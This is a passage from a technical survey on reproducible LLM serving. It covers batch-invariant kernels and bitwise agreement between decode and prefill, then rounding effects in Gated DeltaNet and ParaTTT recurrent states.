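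The server also has to cut long prompts at these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang, gives an example with two prompts of 6,000 tokens and a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass. A full pass would hold all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the pieces have 2,048 keys, this cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second piece, and the cut would fall elsewhere if the first prompt had a different length. The deterministic mode instead cuts the second prompt at a multiple of 2,048 tokens and leaves the rest for the next pass.

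### What the first versions cost

With their batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman. To measure the cost, they generated 1,000 sequences of about 100 tokens with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the default version of vLLM and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel brought it down to 42 seconds, still 62% more than the default. (They also used bitwise equality to keep a reinforcement-learning run stable.)

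LMSYS reduced the average slowdown from deterministic mode to 34% on its own workloads, using two of the three attention backends that SGLang supported. It also counted how many different outputs 50 trials produced as the batch changed. One test produced 18 different outputs in the default mode, while every test produced only one in deterministic mode.

The slowdown applies to every request in a batch, including those that don't need reproducible outputs. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes checking tokens after generation instead, found that a single request needing reproducible outputs cut throughput by 56%.

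### Comparing decode with prefill, bit by bit

Getting the same text every time shows that a server's outputs are repeatable, but decode could still differ from prefill in the same way on every run. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the two agree. They gave each serving program three prompts of random tokens, between 257 and 32,768 tokens long, and had it generate 128 tokens after each. In a separate run, they prefilled each prompt followed by progressively longer parts of the answer, and checked whether the two sets of logits were bitwise equal at all 384 positions.

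They also varied the batch, the size of the prefill chunks and the reuse of stored prefixes. The programs used either FlashAttention 3 (FA3), a widely used attention kernel, or kernels written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. The table gives the number of matching pairs. The last row is for Vosti, the researchers' own serving program.

| Program and attention kernel | Llama-3.1-8B: decode and prefill (of 384) | Gemma3-4B: decode and prefill (of 384) | Gemma3-4B: batch (of 296) | Gemma3-4B: chunks (of 90) | Gemma3-4B: stored prefix (of 14) |
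|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM default, FA3 | 53 | 5 | 70 | 0 | 3 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 384 | 5 | 193 | 0 | 11 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 | 242 | 0 | 13 |
| SGLang default, FA3 | 59 | 5 | 81 | 42 | 2 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 384 | 5 | 206 | 70 | 10 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 | 256 | 70 | 9 |
| Vosti, Triton | 384 | 384 | 296 | 90 | 14 |

On Llama, three of the four production deterministic configurations matched on every pair, in this test and in all the others. So ordinary serving software can make decode and prefill bitwise equal, in bf16 and on long prompts.

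SGLang's Triton configuration matched only 3 of 384 pairs, even though it passed all 296 batch comparisons on the same model. Qin and colleagues explain that its prefill and decode kernels use different numerical algorithms. The three matches are probably the first predictions after the three prompts, which come from prefill in both runs. In the SGLang developers' own test, the Triton configuration always gave one output, which is consistent with this result because they were comparing repeated runs of the same procedure.

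On Gemma, all four production configurations failed in every category. Qin and colleagues trace some of the mismatches to how the kernels handle Gemma 3's limited attention window. FA3 checks an upper limit on the length of the texts in the batch to see whether the window is needed. If it isn't, FA3 can use a kernel variant that divides the keys differently. One long request can therefore change the rounding for every short request in the same batch.

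The problem in vLLM's Triton kernel is subtler. Computing exp(s) for a large attention score s could produce a number too big to store, so attention kernels subtract a reference value m from every score:

output = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ − m) · value(i) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ − m)

In exact arithmetic m cancels, but the rounding depends on it. The kernel normally sets m to the largest score so far, starting from minus infinity. Depending on how it groups the positions, it may first process a block of keys that the mask excludes completely. This can set m to zero, which changes how the later exponentials round.

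These causes account for only some of the mismatches, and Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch needn't be a bug. Their bitwise comparison also doesn't show how often the top token changed.

### What the Vosti proof covers

Qin and colleagues built Vosti so that they could both test and prove that its outputs are reproducible. Vosti chooses its kernels at startup, based only on the model and the hardware, and uses the same ones regardless of load. The proof covers both the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache, and the kernels, which do the arithmetic.

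The engine proof, which they checked with the verification tool Verus, rests on one statement about the cache. Every stored key and value must equal, bit for bit, what the model would compute for that position from its preceding tokens with an empty cache. The statement is trivially true at the start, when nothing is stored. The proof shows that it remains true whenever the engine admits a request, reuses a prefix, deletes old entries or processes new tokens. Each request's logits then depend only on its own tokens. (Before reusing a stored prefix, Vosti compares the actual tokens, because two different texts could have the same hash, the short code that it uses to look them up.)

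This is the same kind of induction as the proof that caching is harmless in exact arithmetic, but it has to hold for rounded numbers, so it needs a guarantee about the order of operations. A separate program provides that guarantee by comparing two runs of the same kernel, such as one on a full batch and one on a single row, and proving that both apply the same operations in the same order to the row in question. Runs of different lengths may process extra blocks that the mask excludes completely. Vosti's attention kernel avoids the problem with m in vLLM because it restores its earlier running totals exactly after such a block, so the extra step has no effect.

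The proof assumes that the Triton compiler and the GPU work as specified and that the two parts of the proof fit together as intended. It also assumes that attention never encounters an infinite or undefined value, which Vosti does not check while running. The proof does not show that the outputs are correct, since, as Qin and colleagues note, a program that always returned all zeros would count as deterministic.

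In testing, Vosti matched all 5,488 pairs across seven Llama and Gemma models. It decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both programs' default modes. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and its proof about 65,000, and it runs on only one GPU.

### Faster ways to keep the order fixed

Much of the slowdown from batch invariance in decode comes from giving up split-KV, which both vLLM and SGLang do in at least some deterministic configurations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek avoids this with two attention kernels. The first assigns each text to a single core. Suppose a chip has 100 cores and the batch has 130 texts. The first 100 texts fill the chip, but the other 30 would leave 70 cores idle. For those 30 texts, DeepSeek uses the second kernel, which spreads each text over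 several cores but adds the terms in the same order as the first. Rounding depends on the order of the additions, not on which core performs them, so the two kernels give identical bits.

DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix multiplication library and in most cases stopped splitting sums. It reports that the new multiplications are at least as fast as split ones in most major scenarios, and it calls the overhead of batch-invariant decoding negligible. It gives no figures for either claim.

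CoRun, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, keeps the standard kernels and controls the batch instead. It relies on a weaker property than batch invariance, which they call position invariance. Let Fₙ be a kernel that processes a batch X of n requests, and let P be any reordering of them. The kernel is position-invariant if

Fₙ(PX) = P · Fₙ(X)

Most standard kernels are position-invariant, meaning that moving a request to another slot doesn't change its result as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore prefills each prompt alone and decodes in batches of exactly 256, filling empty slots with dummy tokens. It turns off split-KV during decode because that technique isn't position-invariant.

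For a batch of 32 requests, one decode step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. Over whole workloads, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gain was smallest on a workload that ended with only one request still running, when almost all of the 256 slots held dummy tokens. With one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode whenever it padded the batch to more than 64 slots. Qi and colleagues built a similar system and found that, with four requests, it took more than three times as long as ordinary batching.

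Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun by running 32 prompts alone and then together, with up to eight tokens per answer. All tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly on three models. Comparing only the tokens would have been a weak test, because the Feynman answers agreed for their first 102 tokens. Comparing the log-probabilities too made the test stricter, but the answers were still short.

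CoRun also doesn't guarantee that decode matches prefill. Its guarantee covers changes in the other requests, the slot and the order of arrival. During decode, the model computes an answer's tokens in batches of 256. Prefilling the finished answer in one pass uses different batch shapes, for which the standard kernels may add numbers in a different order. So a server's results can be repeatable and still differ from an auditor's parallel recomputation.

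Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, kept most of the speed without fixing the batch size. They observed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, and that results vary because the code that chooses between kernels, or sets their parameters, responds to the load. It is hard to tell from the source code whether two choices will give the same results. On Qwen3-30B, 18 configurations of one kernel gave identical bits, while two settings of an attention kernel on another model gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities. Detent analyses the selection code and finds the smallest set of values it must hold constant so that the load doesn't affect the choice. Llama-3.1-70B needed six of these values and Qwen3-30B needed nine.

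Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the default modes of vLLM and SGLang, while their deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The highest ratios come partly from overloaded servers, where a slow program keeps falling further behind. When Xin and colleagues ran each system at a load it could sustain, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report. Detent's speed depends on tuning the constants to the expected traffic, and tuning them for the wrong workload made it up to 4.17 times slower.

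Unlike CoRun, Detent also keeps the order fixed when the boundary between prefill and decode moves. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers from each of three models, then recomputed the log-probabilities of the finished texts. All of them matched the values from sampling bit for bit.

These guarantees hold only for a fixed model, hardware and software version. They usually also require a fixed number of GPUs. When several GPUs share a model, each computes part of a sum, and they then add the parts. vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation describes a fixed order for that addition, but changing the number of GPUs would still change how the sum is divided. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that batch-invariant kernels don't solve this problem.

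## Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model with an exact parallel form

A transformer's key-value cache grows with every token, and each decode step has to read all of it. Recurrent models carry a fixed-size state, so writing the 10,000th token takes no more memory or work than writing the tenth. Gated DeltaNet is a widely used recurrent design that can process a text in parallel or token by token. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent, but in one measurement they gave different most likely next tokens at just under 1% of positions.

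*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma et al., 2026) trained Gated DeltaNet models in which each head has a 128 by 128 state (16,384 numbers). An attention head of the same width caches a key and a value for every token, each with 128 numbers. After 64 tokens, this cache is as large as the Gated DeltaNet state, and after 32,768 tokens it is 512 times as large.

The drawback is that a fixed-size state can't hold an ever longer text exactly. A server also can't cut a state back to an earlier token the way it can cut back a cache, so it has to save a copy of the state at every point where it might need to resume. Many current models are therefore hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, according to *FrontierReplay* (2026). *StateFlow* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among recent models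 with recurrent layers.

### Linear attention in two orders

Gated DeltaNet builds on linear attention, which drops the softmax from ordinary attention. Without it, a single matrix S can summarise all earlier keys and values. The matrix starts at zero, and each token updates it and then reads from it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

Here kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the key, value and query of token t, and oₜ is the layer's output. The product vₜkₜᵀ is a table in which every entry of the value multiplies every entry of the key. This is the recurrent form. To get the parallel form, write Sₜ as the sum of all the updates so far and multiply each one by the query:

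oₜ = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · qₜ), for i from 1 to t

The right-hand side contains no state, so a program can compute the dot products between all queries and all keys at once, set each query's products with later keys to zero, and multiply the result by the values. *RunningTensor* (Herranz-Celotti, Rrapaj and Guigue, 2026) writes this as O = (QKᵀ ⊙ M)V, where M is the causal mask and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

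A three-token example is enough to check that the two forms agree. Each key has two numbers and each value has one, so the state has two numbers.

| Token | Key | Value | State after the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 5 | (5, 0) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 10 | (11, 8) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 | (11, 10) |

Suppose the third token's query is (1, 1). The recurrent form multiplies it by the last state, which gives 11 + 10 = 21. In the parallel form, the dot products of the query with the three keys are 1, 1.4 and 1, so the output is 5 × 1 + 10 × 1.4 + 2 × 1 = 21.

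Plain linear attention never forgets anything. Later designs such as Mamba-2 multiply the state by a decay factor αₜ, between 0 and 1, before each write:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

In the parallel form, each token's contribution is multiplied by all the decay factors that come after it. If every factor is 0.5, the final state in the example is (4.25, 6) and the output is 10.25. The parallel form also gives 5 × 0.25 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 × 1.4 + 2 × 1 = 10.25.

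### The delta rule

Linear attention writes each value to the state regardless of what the state already holds for that key. In the table, reading the second state with the second token's key gives 11 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.8 = 13, although that token's value is 10. The other 3 comes from the first token, whose key partly overlaps with the second token's key.

The delta rule reads the state first and writes only the correction:

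uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + uₜkₜᵀ

The write strength βₜ sets how much of the error to correct. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) describes the update as one step of gradient descent on the squared difference between the value the state returns for the key and the value it should return.

With βₜ = 1 and no decay, the state in the example returns 3 for the second token's key, so the update writes 7 instead of 10. The state becomes (9.2, 5.6), which now returns exactly 10 for that key. For the third token's key, the state returns 5.6, but the token's value is 2, so the update writes −3.6. The final state is (9.2, 2), and the output for the query (1, 1) is 11.2.

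Gated DeltaNet combines the delta rule with decay:

uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − αₜSₜ₋₁kₜ)

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + uₜkₜᵀ

### Computing a chunk at once

This looks impossible to parallelise, because each token has to read the state that the previous token left behind. What makes it possible is that the update is linear in the state. Gated DeltaNet's update has the form

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + Bₜ

where Aₜ and Bₜ depend on token t but not on the state. Two steps then combine into one:

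S₂ = S₀(A₁A₂) + (B₁A₂ + B₂)

A program can compute both brackets before it knows S₀. The same holds for any number of steps, so a whole chunk of tokens acts on the incoming state as one multiplication and one addition. If Aₜ depended on the state, as it would in a model with a nonlinear memory, the program couldn't compute the brackets in advance.

Multiplying all those matrices together would be slow, so practical programs solve for the corrections uₜ instead. Let S be the state entering a chunk, and let γₜ be the product of the decay factors from the start of the chunk up to token t. Substituting the earlier updates into the formula for uₜ gives

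uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − γₜSkₜ − Σⱼ (γₜ/γⱼ)(kⱼ · kₜ) uⱼ), for the tokens j before t in the chunk

*Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced the model, proves this by induction for the first chunk, where S is zero. Each correction depends only on the ones before it, so the coefficients of these equations form a triangle when written as a table. Solving such equations is called a triangular solve and needs only substitution from the top down.

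In the example, tokens 2 and 3 can form a chunk, with (5, 0) as the incoming state. Reading that state with their keys gives 3 and 0, which leaves errors of 10 − 3 = 7 and 2 − 0 = 2. Their keys have a dot product of 0.8, so the equations are

u₂ = 7

0.8u₂ + u₃ = 2

The solution is u₂ = 7 and u₃ = −3.6, the same corrections that the token-by-token calculation produced.

The coefficients depend on the keys, decay factors and write strengths, but not on the incoming state. A GPU can therefore invert the triangular matrices for all chunks at the same time. It then goes through the chunks in order, passing on only the state. The outputs combine what each query reads from the incoming state with what it reads from the corrections within the chunk:

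oₜ = γₜSqₜ + Σⱼ (γₜ/γⱼ)(kⱼ · qₜ) uⱼ, for the tokens j up to and including t

This is the chunkwise-parallel form. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) describes it as a compromise between the recurrent form, which is slow because it takes one step per token, and the fully parallel form, which must build a matrix of all pairs of tokens. For 4,096 tokens in chunks of 64, the state passes through 64 steps instead of the recurrent form's 4,096, and the chunks contain about 262,000 pairs of tokens instead of the full matrix's 16.8 million.

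### Agreement on 99.0% to 99.3% of tokens

Loo and colleagues measured how often the two forms of Gated DeltaNet agree on real hardware, as a reference for the same test on their own ParaTTT, a recurrent model whose parallel form is approximate. In bf16, the chunkwise and token-by-token runs ranked the same token first at 99.0% to 99.3% of positions. Disagreement at 7 to 10 positions in every 1,000 is enough to make many long greedy answers diverge.

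So a disagreement of about 1% between a parallel and a recurrent run doesn't imply that the model computes two different functions. But rounding may not have caused every disagreement, since a small fault in either program would also cause some. Repeating the test in fp32 throughout would help separate the two causes. We also can't tell from top-1 agreement how far the probabilities moved, or whether the top token changed only where the top two were almost tied. Loo and colleagues note that the reference doesn't establish how much of ParaTTT's larger gap comes from rounding.

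The 99% figure applies only to particular programs and to research models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Other software could do better or worse. However, bitwise equality would be harder to reach in Gated DeltaNet than in a transformer. A transformer computes the same attention sum in prefill and decode, so fixing the reduction order can be enough. A chunkwise run of Gated DeltaNet computes dot products between keys and inverts a triangular matrix. The token-by-token run does neither, so the two would round differently even if each added its terms in a fixed order.

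### Where rounding enters

The most important source of error is repeatedly storing the state. During decode, serving programs typically compute each update in fp32 and then store the state, often in bf16. Suppose one entry of the state is 1.0 and decays by 0.1% per token, with nothing new written to it. After one token it should be 0.999. The nearest bf16 numbers are 0.9961 and 1.0, so the program stores 1.0. The same rounding happens at every token, so the entry stays at 1.0, although it should have fallen to 0.37 after 1,000 tokens.

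A chunkwise program that stores the state once every 64 tokens would first apply the decay for the whole chunk, get 0.938 and store 0.9375, so the entry would keep shrinking. Two procedures that are equal in exact arithmetic can thus treat old information quite differently. *Lost in Rounding* (Weng, Chen and Liu, 2026) reports that a bf16 state may ignore any change smaller than about 0.2%.

The chunkwise form can fail numerically when it computes the ratio γₜ/γⱼ. If every decay factor is 0.9, their product after 1,000 tokens is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which even fp32 stores as zero. A ratio that should be 0.9 then becomes zero divided by zero. Afzal, Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) note in *Linear Attention for Efficient Bidirectional Sequence Modeling* that working with logarithms doesn't fully solve this over a whole sequence. Short chunks avoid the problem because the product over 64 tokens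 is still about 0.001. The recurrent form doesn't need these ratios because it applies one decay factor at a time.

Rounding inside the matrix multiplications also matters, and it can be hard to detect from outside. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) compared its own implementation of the Mamba layers with the official ones, checking both outputs and gradients (the derivatives used in training). On sequences of 2,048 tokens, every comparison was within twice the expected rounding error. At 16,384 tokens in bf16, one Mamba 3 gradient exceeded that limit with all five random seeds. In separate constructed tests, the paper measured errors in the gradient for Mamba 3's rotation angles against 64-bit arithmetic. The official module's typical error was 1.4 to 7.4 times that of the new implementation.

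Those tests compared two implementations, not prefill with decode, but they revealed a problem with using fp32 to find structural mismatches. The official Mamba 3 module uses bf16 in its internal calculation even when its inputs and outputs are fp32, so a mismatch that remains after switching to fp32 inputs could still be due to rounding.

### What a bf16 state does to long answers

*LeapQuant* (2026) tracked the state of Qwen3.5-9B over 64,000 decoded tokens. With a bf16 state, the error relative to fp32 grew steadily. Rounding to bf16 every 16 tokens instead of every token made the final error 100 times smaller. This suggests that a chunkwise prefill, which writes the state only at chunk boundaries, should stay closer to the fp32 result than a long decode with a bf16 state.

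The drift also affected accuracy. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, switching from an fp32 to a bf16 state lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 87.9% to 72.1% and GLM-5.3-Flash's from 92.2% to 76.7%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score fell only from 98.5% to 96.8%. GLM-5.3-Flash uses Kimi Delta Attention, a variant of Gated DeltaNet that gives the rows of the state separate decay factors and is also used in Kimi Linear.

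Weng and colleagues investigated why this happens. They gave six hybrid models 590 competition mathematics problems and changed only the format of the recurrent state. Prefill wrote the state once per prompt, while decode could write it up to 32,768 times, the limit on answer length. They also tested stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. In the earlier example, it would store 0.999 as 0.9961 about a quarter of the time and as 1.0 otherwise.

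| Model | Answer length, bf16 relative to fp32 | Answers cut off: fp32 / bf16 / bf16 with stochastic rounding | Accuracy (%): fp32 / bf16 / bf16 with stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 1.20 | 1 / 31 / 0 | 89.3 / 88.8 / 89.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 1.19 | 0 / 17 / 0 | 90.0 / 90.5 / 90.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 1.08 | 36 / 81 / 41 | 92.5 / 87.3 / 92.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 118 / 223 / 111 | 85.6 / 70.8 / 87.6 |
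| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 1.07 | 16 / 24 / 15 | 95.9 / 94.6 / 96.1 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 1.01 | 26 / 27 / not tested | 92.9 / 93.4 / not tested |

Five of the six models wrote longer answers with a bf16 state. Qwen3.5-9B lost the most accuracy, and every answer it lost had hit the length limit. When the researchers reran its cut-off problems with a limit of 128K tokens, the accuracy gap between bf16 and fp32 shrank from about 15 points to 7. With the bf16 state, 93 answers were still unfinished, compared with 44 in fp32, and 79 of those 93 were repeating the same text. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had a milder problem. Of the 31 answers that exceeded the original limit only with the bf16 state, 30 finished with a higher limit.

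The two models tested with greedy decoding also wrote longer answers, so random sampling didn't cause the extra length. The bf16 state also lowered scores outside mathematics. On programming problems, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 lost 12.6 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B lost 13.4.

Stochastic rounding uses the same number of bits, yet it brought four of the five affected models back to about their fp32 answer length and accuracy. The fifth, Nemotron-3, recovered its accuracy but still wrote answers about 5% longer. Weng and colleagues can't explain this, or why Falcon was unaffected. In the *LeapQuant* test, stochastic rounding had reduced the error in the bf16 state only threefold. It probably helps the models so much because it removes the rounding bias. Ordinary rounding can push a slowly changing entry the same way at every step, while random errors partly cancel.

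Rounding a recurrent state can make a model systematically worse, although rounding had no detectable net effect on accuracy when a server reused a transformer's cache.

### Why fixed-text tests can miss the problem

A teacher-forced comparison may not reveal which rounding errors affect the length of a model's answers. Weng and colleagues divided the 3,456 recurrent heads of Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 into eight equal groups by how fast they decay. On fixed text, the slowest group accounted for 49% of the KL divergence between the bf16 and fp32 runs, but applying stochastic rounding to that group alone didn't shorten the model's answers. Applying it to the next two groups, which accounted for 37% and 15%, removed the whole effect on length. In Nemotron-3 and Qwen3.5-9B, the effect seemed to be spread across all heads, so the groups responsible have to be identified separately for each model.

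Perplexity can be just as misleading. In *STEPQuant* (2026), storing the state of Mamba2-2.7B as 8-bit integers raised perplexity on encyclopedia text by only about 1%. *LeapQuant* applied a simple 8-bit format to Qwen3.5-9B, and its AIME score fell from 87.9% to 3.9%. The models and methods differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a small change in perplexity offers little assurance about the accuracy of answers that run to tens of thousands of tokens.

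### Hidden defaults and remedies

Users may not know which format their server uses for the state. If a Qwen3.5 model's configuration file doesn't specify one, vLLM 0.33 uses the model's own format, usually bf16, while SGLang 0.5.21 uses fp32. Weng and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned copy of the model can lose this setting and change precision without warning.

They also describe a bug fix in vLLM for a Nemotron model whose bf16 state caused "runaway generations". Switching the default to fp32 cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 23% to 0.25%. Each state took up twice the memory, but the server completed 2.55 times as many requests per second, presumably because far fewer answers ran to the limit. Even fp16, which is more precise than bf16, isn't always precise enough. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia reported that an fp16 state made answers up to 37% longer,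 and that stochastic rounding fixed this.

*Every Attention Matters* (2025) recommends checking for such problems by giving the training and serving programs the same input and comparing them layer by layer. The check should cover decode as well as prefill, since a serving program could match in prefill and still store its state with too little precision during decode. The paper also recommends fp32 for the accumulated state.

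An fp32 state is the simplest remedy, but it halves the number of requests a server can hold if memory for the state is the limit. Stochastic rounding avoids that reduction, and it needn't slow decoding if the random-number generator is fast. Qwen3.5-9B produced 10,393 tokens per second with stochastic rounding and 10,163 with ordinary rounding.

Another option is to make decode work more like prefill. *DeltaLog* (2026) keeps recent updates in a short list and merges them into the stored state only every few tokens, which in exact arithmetic leaves the model unchanged. *LeapQuant* similarly uses the chunkwise formula to compute each output from the last stored state and the updates since then. It also stores the largest values separately in higher precision. With this method and an 8-bit state, Qwen3.5-9B scored 87.9% on the AIME, the same as with fp32.

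## ParaTTT, a recurrent model whose parallel form is approximate

Gated DeltaNet has an exact parallel form because each update is linear in the state. ParaTTT replaces the state matrix with a small neural network whose updates are nonlinear, so Loo and colleagues train and prefill with a parallel approximation but decode with the exact recurrence. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, the two computations ranked different tokens first at about one position in ten on documents of 4,096 tokens. More precise arithmetic wouldn't remove this mismatch, because it comes from the approximation. The exact recurrence also predicted less accurately, apparently because the model had learned to work with the approximation.

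### A state that is itself a network

In a test-time training layer, the state consists of the weights of a small network, and the layer goes on training that network on every text it processes. Each token still produces a key, a value and a query. The small network f predicts the value from the key. The layer then adjusts the weights W by one step of gradient descent on the squared error, and applies the updated network to the query:

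ℓₜ(W) = ½‖f(kₜ; W) − vₜ‖²

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

oₜ = f(qₜ; Wₜ)

The learning rate ηₜ sets the size of the step. If f is a single matrix, this update is the delta rule. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) introduced TTT-MLP, in which f has two layers with a nonlinear function between them. ParaTTT also uses two layers and adds a decay like Gated DeltaNet's. Its state has two 128 by 128 matrices per head, compared with one in Gated DeltaNet.

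The second layer lets the memory change how it represents keys while it processes a text, which helps with some tasks. Loo and colleagues trained small models to report, after each of 256 binary digits, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. ParaTTT got 97.6% of the answers right and Gated DeltaNet got 63.3%, while guessing would give 50%.

But a second layer also rules out the rearrangement that makes Gated DeltaNet parallel. In a two-layer network, each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's current weights. A program can't combine the updates for tokens 1 to 64 in advance, because it can't compute the gradient at token 64 until it has made the first 63 updates.

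### Stale gradients and repeated refinement

TTT-MLP avoids this problem by dividing the text into blocks, usually of 16 tokens, and computing every gradient in a block at the weights Wₛ that enter it:

Wₜ = Wₛ − Σⱼ ηⱼ∇ℓⱼ(Wₛ), for the tokens j from s + 1 to t

The program can compute these gradients in parallel, but they are stale because they ignore changes made by earlier tokens in the same block. Smaller blocks reduce the error but require more sequential steps. With blocks of 16 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens takes 256 steps.

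A network with one weight per layer shows the effect. Suppose it predicts a × b × key, both weights start at 1, the learning rate is 0.25, and two tokens in a row have key 1 and value 2. The first prediction is 1, which is 1 too low, so both weights rise to 1.25. The exact method computes the second gradient at these new weights, where the prediction is 1.56, so it makes a smaller correction that brings both weights to 1.387 and the prediction to 1.92. The block method computes the second gradient at the original weights, so it adds 0.25 to each weight again, which brings both to 1.5 and makes the prediction overshoot to 2.25.

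ParaTTT starts with a guess at the gradients of the hidden layer (the first of the two) for all tokens at once, and improves the guess in rounds. In each round, holding these gradients fixed makes the hidden layer's updates linear in its state, so a chunkwise-parallel program can compute its output at every token. The second layer then follows an ordinary gated delta rule, which the program also computes in parallel and without approximation. The program then works backwards from the second layer's errors to new hidden-layer gradients for the next round. After the last round, it makes one more forward pass to get the outputs.

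In the example, the initial guess is that both hidden-layer gradients are zero. The first round changes them to −1 and −0.94. The first gradient is correct, but the second should be −0.55. A program that stopped here would predict 2.06, which is closer to the exact answer than the block method's prediction. A second round corrects the second gradient and gives the exact answer, 1.92.

Loo and colleagues measured the error and running time of both methods on a random network and 4,096 tokens.

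| Method | Error relative to the exact recurrence | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| ParaTTT, 1 round | 5.2% | 1.8 |
| ParaTTT, 2 rounds | 1.3% | 2.4 |
| ParaTTT, 3 rounds | 0.33% | 3.0 |
| ParaTTT, 4 rounds | 0.09% | 3.6 |
| TTT-MLP, blocks of 4 | 1.2% | 86.6 |
| TTT-MLP, blocks of 16 | 3.1% | 22.2 |
| TTT-MLP, blocks of 32 | 4.8% | 11.7 |

ParaTTT is a better approximation than TTT-MLP for the time it takes, but it has a structural mismatch between prefill and decode because it approximates the recurrence during prefill but not during decode. TTT-MLP can avoid this mismatch if the server decodes with the same blocks and stale gradients used in training, as Loo and colleagues did in their tests. The two modes then compute the same function, though it is a crude version of gradient descent.

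### When the refinement converges

The exact gradients are a fixed point of the procedure, meaning that a round leaves them unchanged. Loo and colleagues also prove that each full round makes the gradient of at least one more token exact, because the first token's gradient depends on no earlier update, the second token's depends only on the first, and so on. All the gradients for a text of T tokens are therefore exact after T rounds, but running that many rounds loses the advantage of working in parallel.

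In practice, ParaTTT uses two rounds and moves only 80% of the way to the new guess in each, a precaution called damping. This leaves even the first token's gradient 4% short of its correct value, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

A second theorem gives a condition under which the guess improves quickly everywhere. It applies to a slightly simplified ParaTTT and depends mainly on

ε = η / (1 − α)

where η is the largest learning rate and α the largest decay factor. An update survives for roughly 1/(1 − α) tokens, so ε measures how much the updates can pile up. If it is small, an error in one token's gradient has little effect on the others. One round multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most ρ, and for ε up to ¼,

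ρ ≤ (10c² + 3h) ε Q²

Here c and h bound the slope and curvature of the nonlinear function, and Q bounds the size of the values and the initial weights. If ρ is below 1, the error after n rounds with damping λ is at most (1 − λ(1 − ρ))ⁿ times the initial error, however long the text is.

The trained models are far from meeting this condition. With ParaTTT's nonlinear function and Q = 1, the version of the theorem closest to these models requires ε below about 0.07. In a typical layer, the ratio of learning rate to 1 − α is about 4 for the output weights and 7 to 9 for the hidden weights, and in some layers it reaches 100. The theorem also assumes shorter keys and a smoother way of limiting the hidden layer's output than the models use.

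The refinement can still work when the condition isn't met, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The random network in the table had a learning rate of 0.2 and a decay of 0.98, which gives a ratio of 10, and its error still fell about fourfold with each round. But the proof gives no guarantee for trained models, so agreement between their parallel and token-by-token predictions has to be measured.

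### Prefill and decode on whole documents

Loo and colleagues compared the two computations on held-out text from SlimPajama, a large training corpus. They used 16 documents of 4K tokens, eight of 16K and eight of 32K. The table gives the 1.3-billion-parameter model's top-1 agreement between a prefill of the whole document and the exact recurrence run from the first token.

| Document length | Prefill with 2 rounds | Prefill with 10 rounds |
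|---|---|---|
| 4K | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| 16K | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| 32K | 86.8% | 92.3% |

On the 4K documents, ten rounds reduce the disagreement from 10.5% to 5.3% of positions. That is still at least five times the disagreement between the two forms of Gated DeltaNet, where rounding is the only known cause. Agreement is lower on longer documents, but the model was trained only on sequences of 4K tokens, so these documents also test it beyond its training length.

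The disagreement makes predictions worse. Processing the 4K documents with the exact recurrence raised perplexity by 5.1% compared with the two-round prefill. In a test closer to actual use, Loo and colleagues prefilled the first part of a document with two rounds and processed the rest one token at a time. Perplexity on the rest rose by 6.4% when each part had 8K tokens and by 10.4% when each had 16K. The increases were about half as large for a smaller model with 340 million parameters.

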